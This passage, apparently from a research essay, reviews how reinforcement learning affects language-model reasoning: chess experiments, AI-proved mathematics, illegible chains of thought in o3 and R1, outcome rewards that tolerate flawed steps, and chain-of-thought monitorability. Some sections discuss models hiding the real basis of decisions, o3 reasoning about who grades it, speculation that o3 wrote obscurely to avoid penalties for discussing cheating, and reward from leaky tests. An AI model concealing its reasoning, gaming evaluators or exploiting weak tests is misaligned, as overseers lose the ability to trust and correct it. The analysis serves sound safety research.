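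Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, found a similar limit in general-purpose language models. They trained the models on chess puzzles and used a chess network to score each move, which gives much more information than a right-or-wrong reward. All the models still leveled off far below expert strength. The researchers found evidence that the models had learned too little about chess in pretraining and that RL alone might not make up for it.

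RL is still worth using. In the chess experiments, the best share of computing power to devote to RL rose with the total computing power available, from 5% to 32% for the models with 20 million parameters. A formula fitted to all the runs gave about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. Once pretraining has made good moves reasonably likely, more pretraining helps less, and practice at choosing among those moves becomes more valuable.

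To see whether this carried over to language, Shen and colleagues pretrained a model with about a billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They saved 14 copies during pretraining and gave each the same supervised examples and RL. Again, copies with a lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and copies with more pretraining improved faster. This supports the link between imitation and RL, but unlike in chess, the researchers didn't test whether RL made nearly absent solutions more likely. That test would be much harder in mathematics, where a correct step can take many forms.

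### What AI mathematics shows

The chess models are tiny, and a far more capable system might invent strategies that they could not. Proofs of open problems are an obvious place to look for such strategies, since no training text contains them in full. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), this one needed none and revealed hidden connections between existing ones. Alexander Dunn, who helped develop some of the techniques it uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

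A proof like this goes beyond the model's training text, yet specialists can still follow it. It combines ideas in a new way, but each part belongs to an established subject. A model could contribute a great deal to mathematics by combining human ideas that nobody had thought to connect.

The Riemann hypothesis itself is a less settled case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof the next day and confirmed that it was valid.

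In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. These are nearly the same alternatives as the ones at issue here, and nobody has yet shown publicly which one the proof contains. Williams writes that the proof is too long, broad and rough to tell whether it has new ideas. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

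The difficulty of reading the proof is poor evidence that its ideas are alien. Alpöge released no explanation in ordinary language and first said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. As Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later called that figure a joke, said the real length was 60,000 pages, and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. A reader can check any line of such a proof without seeing the strategy, just as a printout of a network's multiplications doesn't explain how the network adds numbers. The ideas hidden in the proof could be familiar or new.

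Mathematicians have begun to explain Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk in Cambridge on December 1 that drew hundreds of mathematicians. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival proof of about 900 pages without AI, and others are still checking it. If it is correct, comparing the two proofs could show whether Claude used an approach that a person would use.

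Even a wholly new concept in the proof would not show that RL had found it, because Claude was also trained by imitation and Alpöge worked on the proof too. According to McBurnett, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that his part was larger earlier. To credit RL, one would need to give the same problem to a copy of Claude with the same pretraining but no RL. Even then, the copy might fail only because the proof has many steps.

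### An experiment that could settle it

The most direct test would be to remove a strategy from everything a model imitates and check whether the model learns it through RL. Chess is a good place to start because Lichess labels its puzzles by tactic. Researchers could choose one tactic, such as the smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king trapped by its own pieces. They would delete every game and supervised example that contains it, then run RL on a mix of puzzles that includes some smothered mates. For comparison, they would train other copies of the model on imitation data in which the tactic appears in one game in a million, one in ten thousand, or one in a hundred.

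If RL depends on examples to reweight, the copies should learn the tactic much more slowly as it becomes rarer, and the copy trained without it might not learn it at all. If RL can discover strategies, that copy should eventually catch up. Before RL, the researchers would also need to record the probability the model assigns to each move of the winning line, given the earlier moves. A model trained on knight checks and trapped kings separately may already treat every move as plausible. RL would then be combining familiar steps, as Yuan and colleagues describe. Learning the line would count as finding a new kind of step only if at least one move had been extremely improbable before RL.

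The smothered mate would test discovery but not legibility, because people already understand it. To test legibility, the researchers would need to look for winning ideas that appear after RL and are missing from human games. They could then teach those ideas to strong players, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's concepts, and include a control group that only practices. The players would have to find the right move and explain why it works.

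A university could run a first version of this experiment. Shen and colleagues report that 2,000 steps of RL on their 50-million-parameter model took about 160 hours on one modern AI chip. Repeating the experiment in language would be harder, mainly because of the filtering. A program can find every smothered mate in a collection of games, but the same mathematical idea can appear in text under many different names or without being named at all.

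## Is unreadable reasoning text doing any work?

If RL led a language model to a strategy that people couldn't follow, the first sign might be unreadable text, which some chains of thought do contain. But a model might write such text because it helps solve the problem, or only because nothing in training removed it. In the second case, the text is not evidence about the strategy. Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to tell the two cases apart.

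### Jose's study and the attempts to repeat it

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 reasoning models. In its main test, DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 science questions from GPQA Diamond three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then graded each chain of thought, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read.

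R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 3.78. The worst passages mixed random words, nonsense phrases and foreign characters, although the final answers were coherent. Claude models were noticeably easier to read. Larger models trained in the same way tended to write less legibly, and harder questions also made the text less legible.

The figure for R1 has proved unreliable. Jose had accessed R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting open models, and nostalgebrist suspected that one of these companies had misconfigured the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebrist reran Jose's code with a different host.

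| Host of R1 | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.31 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.28 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

No chain of thought in the rerun scored above 5. On the questions where Targon's text had been worst, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. The gap probably comes from a fault in Targon's setup rather than from reduced numerical precision, since both companies appear to have run the model at the same precision. Jose found the rerun convincing and agreed that the paper's evidence didn't support some of its claims, but pointed out that garbled reasoning could still be better than none.

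*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes another failed attempt to reproduce R1's gibberish and finds problems with the scoring. GPT-4o was consistent when it graded the same text again, but other judge models gave different scores. Scores also rose when a model switched languages coherently or was simply confused. The least legible text in this attempt was a long answer to a chemistry problem, full of second thoughts but readable throughout.

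R1's score of 4.30 therefore mostly reflects the behavior of one server, and R1-Zero's score may have the same problem, though DeepSeek itself reported that R1-Zero was hard to read. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) proposes a more practical standard, whether a weaker model can use the reasoning. This standard does not rely on a judge's impression, but text that helps a weaker model might still confuse a person.

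### Why the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the odd words mean something

Jose's other main result, from QwQ, may depend less on the host. Jose cut off QwQ's chain of thought where it became illegible and made the model answer from what it had written so far. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose took as a sign that the illegible parts contribute to performance.

But cutting a text short removes everything after the cut. Suppose a model adds 36 and 59 by writing "6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1", then "illusions vantage illusions", then "3 + 5 + 1 = 9". If a researcher cuts the text at the first "illusions", the model also loses the step for the tens. It might get the sum wrong even if the odd words did nothing. For comparison, the researcher could cut legible chains of thought at the same point and see whether accuracy falls as much.

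Removing only the odd words could still lower accuracy, even if they mean nothing. Each extra token gives the network another pass of computation, and later tokens can use the results. Jose has suggested that odd tokens may help in this way, and expected that removing them would make performance worse, but not much worse. Removing them also leaves the model with a kind of text it was never trained on, which could cause mistakes by itself.

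In another test, Jose sampled 100 attempts at each of 100 questions to see whether the more legible attempts were right more often. There was very little correlation overall, although on many individual questions legibility went with higher or lower accuracy. If the gibberish were a superior language for reasoning, one would expect the illegible attempts to do better. (A model that is stuck may also be more likely to write gibberish, which would hide some of the benefit.)

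### The vocabulary of OpenAI's o3

OpenAI ran o3 on its own servers, so a badly configured host can't explain that model's strange writing. When nostalgebrist gave R1 and o3 the same chemistry question, R1 puzzled over the compound's name in full sentences, while o3 wrote things like "But vantage illusions parted" and "Let's marinade."

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, compared o3's reasoning with web text from 2017. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times more common in o3's reasoning. At that rate, a word that normally appears once in ten million words would appear about once in 170. Apollo's Bronson Schoen says in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an August 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, that these words started at about their normal frequency and became much more common as capabilities training went on. They were even more frequent on GPQA, a science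 benchmark, than in alignment tests. The vocabulary is therefore unlikely to exist mainly to hide misconduct, since a model has little to hide when it answers a chemistry question.

By contrast, Schoen attributes the long repetitions mostly to o3's safety training. Loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer in the reasoning that OpenAI released from before that stage. For safety training, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the company's policies and includes supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text. If that fine-tuning caused the loops, the best-known examples of o3's gibberish come from imitation training and are poor evidence about how an outcome reward affects language.

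*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* offers a rival explanation: OpenAI punished o3 for reasoning openly about cheating, and o3 learned to write obscurely. This is speculation, and a reader's reply gives good reasons to doubt it. OpenAI knew the danger of such training before it trained o3. In one comparison, monitors also predicted o3's behavior from its reasoning better than they predicted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, even though Sonnet's text is much cleaner. Deliberate obscurity would also require control over the chain of thought, and OpenAI has found that RL reduces this control. In one run on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the model's score for controlling its reasoning text fell by more than a factor of ten.

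Words did change meaning during capabilities training, by contrast. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which Schoen wrote with Jenny Nitishinskaya, tracks o3's use of the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across saved copies of the model. Early on, o3 rarely used them. Later it used them more, and more often to refer to something outside its scenario, such as whatever might be grading it. It also used "Redwood", the name of a research organisation, for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In five test environments, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI".

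These words seem to contribute to the reasoning, because o3 used them while working out who would check its answer and what they would reward. They are also much harder to spot than "illusions", because a program can find overused words by counting them, but the researchers noticed that "scoreboard" had changed its meaning only after extensive manual reading. A monitor that flagged only gibberish would catch the loops but miss these words, which seem to matter more to the reasoning.

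Many of o3's other odd words fall somewhere in between. Schoen estimates that terms like "illusions" make sense about a third of the time, usually when their meaning is close to the English one. They never seem to stand for something unrelated, such as a truck, but they don't have fixed definitions either. Schoen's best guess is that the model first repeated the words and later found occasional uses for them.

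nostalgebrist asked o3 to explain a phrase made of eight words it often uses. o3 counted letters, tried initials and looked for a cipher, then lapsed into writing the phrase 14 times in a row without connecting this to the question. o3 couldn't explain its vocabulary, but this doesn't prove that the vocabulary was useless. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 but couldn't describe how it did so.

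Schoen and nostalgebrist disagree about a great deal, but both think the long loops probably do nothing useful and expect that removing every use of words like "Myself" and "Redwood" would do some harm.

### Later models

Later OpenAI models shared some of o3's habits and added others. Published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain "marinade" and "illusions". According to Schoen, OpenAI's models from GPT-5 on sometimes replace the last word of a sentence with a blank in quotation marks. They also write long runs of dots. Two published chains of thought from GPT-5.2 have none of o3's odd words, but two examples are too few to show a trend.

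Apollo's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex provide the clearest later measurement. About 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often fitted the English sentences around them, so translating them would make much of this text readable. They were more common when the model's reasoning had degraded into loops.

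For more recent models, the public evidence is mostly anecdotal. Schoen mentions complaints that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable write heavily in their own terminology during long tasks. Sullivan and Koller give an example of Claude's style, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge." This is tiresome but understandable, closer to office jargon than to o3's loops. No comparable token counts seem to be public for GPT-6 Astra or its competitors.

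### Shorthand that saves nothing

1a3orn has listed six possible causes of strange reasoning text: a more efficient language, useless leftovers from training, a way for the model to clear its context, deliberate concealment, natural drift, and conflict between tendencies within the model. The first is the most worrying for legibility, because developers would have to give up some performance to keep the text readable. 1a3orn could also test it, because a language invented to save tokens should use fewer of them.

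For the check, 1a3orn gave logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals to DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers had penalized long answers. The model's reasoning began in fairly complete sentences but gradually dropped verbs and spaces and shortened the animals' names, which looked like a compressed language in the making.

But the abbreviations didn't save tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while the model's abbreviations "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat", "Bird" and their abbreviations "Ct" and "Bd" are all one token. One passage of shorthand took 92 tokens, but only 89 after 1a3orn restored the full words. A length penalty would slightly favor the full words, so it can't have selected these abbreviations directly. They make sense as an imitation of human notes, since a person who writes "Dg" saves a letter.

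Mistakes in the occasional Chinese text also suggest a human source. In one chain of thought, a model wrote 也不知到, which is meaningless, instead of 也不知道, which means roughly "don't know either". Both phrases end in a character pronounced *dào*. People usually type Chinese by spelling out the sound and then picking a character, so this is an easy mistake to make when typing in a hurry. Models don't type, so this one presumably learned the error from text that people had typed.

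This is good evidence about where the shorthand came from, but it doesn't rule out a role for reward. Dropping the word "is" saves a token. The length penalty might have made the whole style of hurried notes more common, including its wasteful abbreviations, because the style is shorter on average. In that case RL changed how the model writes by favoring one human style over another. A reader can follow such notes with some effort. But human notes don't repeat "illusions" fifty times, and 1a3orn treats the strangeness of OpenAI's early reasoning models as a separate phenomenon.

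### Leftovers from training

The loops may instead be vestigial reasoning, useless text that RL reinforced because it happened to appear in successful attempts. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

Meta has reported something similar in CWM, a coding model with public weights. Gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it became rarer early in RL. It could increase again later, when some attempts containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them.

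Vestigial text can also be readable. Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a model to approve or reject loan applications, rewarding it for following a hidden rule. After training, Arditi made the model decide without writing any reasoning. It made mostly the same decisions, with a small loss of accuracy. The network had learned to apply the rule in a single pass, and the reward gave it no incentive to stop writing.

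Training can favor reasoning that leaves out the real basis for a decision. Suppose a model is rewarded for approving only applicants with a negative income, but isn't told this rule. If it mentions income in its reasoning, it will probably follow common sense and approve the wrong people. Attempts that discuss something else will earn more reward on average, so training will reinforce them, and the network will learn to use income without mentioning it. The resulting text is misleading, even though it is easy to read and contains no hidden code.

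If strange text is vestigial, a length penalty should gradually remove it, since it uses tokens without increasing reward. 1a3orn suggests that nonsense clears the context, and models do sometimes come out of a loop and try a new approach. If loops help in this way, a model should be more likely to change its approach after a loop than after the same number of ordinary tokens, and almost any filler should work as well as "illusions".

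### Inherited habits

A model may learn some odd text from an earlier model's reasoning rather than from its own RL. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI prepared GPT-5 for RL by training it on o3's reasoning, in which case GPT-5 would have learned "marinade" by imitation. Schoen has noticed that "let's craft", which o3 often writes as it moves from reasoning to its final answer, has persisted through several generations of models.

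If a model inherits its odd words from the examples it imitates, those words should already be present when RL starts, and they should become rarer if developers remove them from the examples first. Such filtering may be difficult because almost all of o3's published transcripts contain some strange wording, which would leave few clean examples. Inheritance also doesn't explain where the habit began.

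### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Deleting the odd words is a weak test of whether the model uses them, because accuracy could drop for several reasons. Researchers could learn more by comparing different replacements for those words and by repeating the training from the same starting point.

| Explanation | Replace odd text with plain English | Replace it with as many dots | Repeat the training run |
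|---|---|---|---|
| Useful private language | Accuracy falls, or the text gets much longer | Accuracy falls | Compressed text returns, perhaps with other words |
| Drift | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | Different words change meaning |
| Vestigial leftovers | No meaning to translate | Accuracy holds | Different leftovers appear |
| Filler that allows more computation | No meaning to translate | Accuracy holds, but deleting the text hurts | Some kind of filler returns |
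| Human shorthand | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | Similar shorthand returns |
| Inheritance | Depends on the original cause | Depends on the original cause | The same words return unless developers filter them out |

Replacing the unreadable words produces text that the model wouldn't have written, so the researchers should make similar edits to ordinary passages for comparison. They could also train the model briefly on the edited text. If its accuracy recovers, it didn't need the original wording. Another test is to swap in odd words from a different problem. If this lowers accuracy more than replacing the words with dots does, the particular words carry information.

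Sullivan and Koller ran a version of the test in the last column with small models. They trained three base models with RL and with supervised fine-tuning, five times each. Other models then read part of a chain of thought, without the question, and guessed which answer the writer would give. For Llama and Gemma, the RL-trained copies were worse at guessing one another's answers than the supervised copies were, as expected from drift. For Qwen, the RL-trained copies were better. Qwen's base model could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement under RL came from learning to stop after answering.

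Readers will also do badly on this measure if the writer leaves the decisive step until the end, even if the words are clear. Asking readers what particular words refer to would test the words' meaning more directly.

Another approach is to make ordinary wording useful during training and see what the model loses. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a stronger "senior" model learns while a weaker "junior" model, whose weights stay fixed, can take over the writing between words. The senior therefore does better if the junior can continue from its text. The senior's word choice stayed closer to the junior's than under ordinary GRPO. If a model trained this way can match the accuracy of one whose language has drifted, the drifted language wasn't necessary for that accuracy.

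Outsiders can't run these tests on o3, because OpenAI doesn't publish its raw reasoning, and R1 turned out to be a poor substitute. Meta's CWM looks more promising, since its developers saw gibberish increase during RL. They could start by comparing copies of the model saved before and after the increase, and checking whether the later copies still solve the same problems when dots replace the gibberish.

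## When does rewarding the answer make the written steps correct?

A chain of thought can be in plain English and still be wrong. Attempt C at 36 + 59 earned full reward despite containing the step "6 + 9 = 25". But an outcome reward can favor correct steps on average, as long as they lead to right answers more often than flawed steps do.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, work out how strong this effect is under GRPO. Suppose correct reasoning gives the right answer with probability *a*, flawed reasoning gives it with probability *c*, and a share *p* of attempts reason correctly. The mean reward is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. Subtracting the mean from *a* or *c* and dividing by the standard deviation of the reward, *s*, gives the average advantage of each kind of attempt:

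$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(1-p)(a-c)}{s} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = \frac{-p\,(a-c)}{s}$$

In the addition example, careful carrying gives *a* = 0.9 and careless carrying gives *c* = 0.2. With *p* = 0.3, the mean reward is 0.41 and *s* is about 0.49, so correct reasoning gets an average advantage of about +1.0 and flawed reasoning about −0.43.

These are only averages. A flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer gets +1.20, the same as an attempt with correct reasoning that reaches it. Training discourages flawed reasoning because four in five flawed attempts fail and get −0.83 each.

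Wen and colleagues prove that the average update makes correct reasoning more likely under two assumptions. The first is that *a* is greater than *c*, which they expect because pretraining teaches a model which conclusions follow from which steps. The second is that each group of attempts is large enough to give stable averages and includes both successes and failures. They acknowledge that the first assumption can fail, for instance when a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers, and that RL may then reinforce the bias.

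However, the algebra applies to any two kinds of attempt with different success rates, not just to correct and incorrect reasoning. Wen and colleagues substitute long and short answers to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer. If we substitute the opaque method and careful carrying, the reward favors the opaque method, because it is right slightly more often. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect RL to make reasoning sounder, but not easier to follow.

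### When a wrong method pays as well as a right one

The pressure toward correct steps depends on the gap between *a* and *c*. With *a* fixed at 0.9 and *p* at 0.3, the pressure changes with *c* as follows.

| Success rate of flawed reasoning (*c*) | Advantage of correct reasoning | Advantage of flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +1.00 | −0.43 |
| 0.50 | +0.58 | −0.25 |
| 0.80 | +0.19 | −0.08 |
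| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Guessing raises *c*. On a yes-or-no question, a model that reasons badly and then guesses will still be right half the time. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a multiple-choice physics question about two pairs of magnets. The picture showed the first pair with their south poles facing each other. The model claimed that these magnets attracted each other but still chose the right option.

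Weak tests can do more damage than guessing because they make the same mistake every time. If a checker reverses its verdict at random in a fraction *e* of cases, the gap between *a* and *c* shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. At 15% random errors, 70% of the gap remains and correct reasoning still has the advantage. But if a test suite misses an error, a program with that error passes every time the model writes it, so its success rate is 1.

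Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such holes affect training. MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and a later project added about a hundred more. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of these tasks, rewarding some copies for passing the original tests and others for passing the added ones.

Many programs rewarded under the original tests failed the added tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 cases and found real bugs in about 48% of them. Yet after 400 steps, the copies trained on the thorough tests were only 0.2 percentage points better on new tasks. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs started near its long-run level, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. RL seems to have preserved existing mistakes without teaching the model to exploit the tests. Two other small models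 also showed no growth in wrongly rewarded programs. A more capable model might behave differently, since it would be better at finding new flaws in the tests.

### How many flawed steps survive

Before reasoning models existed, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding answers with imitating written steps in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems in two main ways. One version imitated worked solutions written by people. The other started with only five worked examples, then repeatedly sampled its own solutions and imitated those with the right answer, a simple form of RL with an outcome reward.

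The two versions gave wrong final answers about equally often, 22.3% of the time after imitation and 23.5% after RL. But when human raters checked solutions with right answers, they found a faulty step in 11.4% of them after imitation and 19.8% after RL. The size of this difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The rates are about 5% and 8% when counting only faults that both raters saw, and 18% and 32% when counting faults that either saw.

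One of the faulty solutions was to a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled six, and got the right answer, 12. The calculation was sound, but the sentence explaining it was nonsense. This error did not affect the reward, which depended only on the final number.

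Uesato and colleagues also found that final answers alone can be used to train a model to judge reasoning steps. They trained a second model to predict, after each step, whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained to predict only 77%, probably because recognizing a sound step was easier than working out the final answer. When the researchers used this model's scores to choose which solutions to imitate, faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

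They warn that mathematics is a favorable case, because a mistake in the working usually makes the answer wrong. In the formula, that means a low *c*. When the reward is a user's reported satisfaction, manipulating the user might earn as much reward as helping them, or more.

Wen and colleagues looked for the predicted improvement in Qwen2.5-32B. They changed pass@k so that an attempt counted only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model checked each chain of thought several times. The base model caught up with its RL-trained version under ordinary pass@k as the number of attempts grew, but under the stricter measure the RL-trained version stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts.

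Some of the base model's pass@k score evidently came from right answers with bad reasoning, which is expected when guessing works. The stricter measure still can't distinguish a new solution from a very rare one. The advantage was also less clear on easier mathematics problems and absent on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions.

In their own training run, Wen and colleagues found that the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first training steps. But on easy questions, many right answers still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps, even though almost every answer was right by then. The formula helps explain this. If *a* is 0.99, *c* is 0.9 and half the attempts use correct reasoning, every answer will be right in about 40% of groups of sixteen, and those groups will provide no training signal.

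Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *FAPO* that, in three models tested before any further training, 20% to 40% of right answers came with flawed reasoning. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

For that share to hold steady while correct reasoning becomes more common, flawed reasoning must also become more likely to reach the right answer. In the example with *a* = 0.9, *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2, about 34% of right answers come from flawed reasoning. If *p* doubles to 0.6 and the share is still 34%, *c* must have risen to 0.7. The model would then be getting better at reaching right answers through flawed reasoning, which weakens the pressure to abandon it.

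The two studies used different models and different judges, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. Ding and colleagues found that many language models are too strict as judges and flag things like an unsimplified fraction. The trend within each study is therefore more reliable than the exact share of flawed reasoning it reports.

### Training on moves or on lines

The supervised examples that come before RL can affect whether a model's answer follows from its reasoning. Dionisopoulos and colleagues tested this in chess with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that initially proposed a legal move only 8% of the time. It wrote its reasoning in English, unlike Shen and colleagues' chess models, which reasoned only in moves.

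The researchers compared two main kinds of example, both generated with a chess engine. A best-move example shows a position and the strongest move. A best-line example continues for four to six moves, counting each player's moves separately, and ends with the change in the engine's evaluation. Neither contains any explanation. For the largest runs, they mixed in smaller amounts of other material, including reasoning written by a stronger language model, for a total of 60 million tokens of training text.

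They then applied RL to about 16,000 questions. The model had to choose a move, pick the best or worst of five moves, or list a piece's legal moves. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, and there was no KL penalty. They trained a third model on best moves and then on lines before RL, so it saw twice as many examples.

| After RL | Best moves | Lines | Best moves, then lines |
|---|---|---|---|
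| Chosen moves that were legal | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Average rank of legal moves chosen (1 is best) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Picked the best of five moves | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Picked the worst of five moves | 58% | 62% | 64% |
| Moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal | 83% | 88% | 90% |
| Quality of reasoning, before and after RL | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 | 5.1 → 4.8 |

The best-move model chose somewhat stronger moves than the line model, but its reasoning stopped matching its choices. In one case it discussed moving its king to f2 and activating its rooks, then played b2b3, which it had never mentioned. The line model's reasoning stayed mostly faithful, and its reward was steadier during RL. The quality scores in the table, on a scale of 1 to 10, average a language model's ratings for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness.

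Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that training on lines taught the model how a position develops and how to evaluate the result, so it had something useful to write. Training on best moves may instead have taught it to choose strong moves internally but not to explain them. If so, good and bad reasoning would lead to much the same move, *a* would be close to *c*, and the reward would do little to improve the text.

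The best-move model's reasoning nevertheless became more accurate in one respect: 48% of the moves it mentioned were legal before RL, and 83% were afterwards. A reader who checked only whether the moves were legal would have trusted the reasoning more after RL, even though it had lost its connection to the answer.

The comparison is limited because the researchers used one base model and report one large run of each kind. Lines helped much less in smaller runs with 15 million tokens, where the quality of reasoning fell from 4.7 to 3.1 after training on lines and to 2.4 after training on best moves. The judge's faithfulness ratings also correlated only moderately with those of two of the researchers (0.68 and 0.43).

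Imitating text that looks like careful reasoning can give poor results. Another set of examples described a chess engine's search in English, including the moves it considered, the likely replies and the reasons for rejecting a line. After RL, the model trained on these examples chose weak moves, and its reasoning quality fell from 4.4 to 2.3. A program had generated the text from stock phrases, and a small test model soon learned to predict 71% of its tokens with near certainty, compared with 24% for lines of moves, so most of the training went into repeating phrases instead of learning chess.

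RL could also increase reward without improving reasoning. When the researchers trained a model only to choose moves, its share of legal moves rose from 34% to 82%, but the average rank of those legal moves fell from 0.63 to 0.52. More than half were trivial, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling a rook. Such moves are usually legal, so they earn some reward even if the model barely understands the position.

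### Monitorability that nobody asked for

RL can also make reasoning more informative when it rewards only correct answers and the required format. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) studied when this happens by training copies of two small models on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, or a mixture of these. Both models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had already imitated long chains of thought.

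To measure monitorability, the researchers mostly added hints to questions and had another model read the chain of thought for signs that the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the monitor's success rate on cases with an influence times its success rate on cases without one. A monitor with success rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.72, and one that always reports an influence scores zero.

| Training data | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
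|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These averages over the two models hide some losses. Training Qwen3-4B on science, for example, made it noticeably harder to monitor on code. Most of the improvement in monitorability came early in training, and it did not reliably come with better task performance. Instruction-following data helped most consistently, even when added after 600 steps on the other subjects. Xiong and colleagues suspect that practice at satisfying explicit constraints ties a model's reasoning more closely to its output.

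The gains in monitorability may come partly from RL making a model's outputs less varied. On most tasks, the saved copies of a model with less varied output were easier to monitor. On medical questions, the correlation between variety and monitorability was about −0.82 for the smaller model. Training on hard problems produced much less monitorable reasoning (an average score of 0.21) than training on easy ones (0.39), possibly because the model rarely succeeded on hard problems, so RL had little to reinforce and the model's output stayed varied.

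This explanation makes the improvement less reassuring, because a model could just as well narrow its output to an opaque method. The evidence is also correlational, so it doesn't prove that narrowing caused the improvement.

The other proposed cause is a shift in attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens. In more monitorable copies, the reasoning and the answer both drew more on the question, while the answer often drew less on the reasoning. Since the hints were in the question, a model that drew more on the question might mention them more often even if its answer didn't depend on its written reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could give "a false sense of monitorability".

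They therefore also changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed with it. Copies of Qwen3-4B that scored well on one test usually scored well on the other, though the agreement was less consistent for the smaller model. This is some evidence that the hint test measures more than attention to the question, which can't by itself show whether a model used its reasoning.

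### Steps the model cannot do without

Written reasoning is most likely to be accurate when the model can't reach the answer without it. In the parity task, the small transformer could only guess unless it wrote out the running products, and an error in one of them would usually make the answer wrong. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 internally, so its account of carrying the 1 could be wrong without affecting the sum.

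To include this difference in the formula, suppose a network finds the answer internally with probability *h*, whatever it writes, and otherwise depends on its written steps. The gap between the success rates of correct and flawed text then shrinks from *a* − *c* to (1 − *h*)(*a* − *c*). In the addition example, an *h* of 0.9 would reduce the gap from 0.70 to 0.07 and the advantage of correct text from +1.0 to about +0.21. So when a model needs its written steps, they have to contain information that determines the answer, and the reward can also select for correct information.

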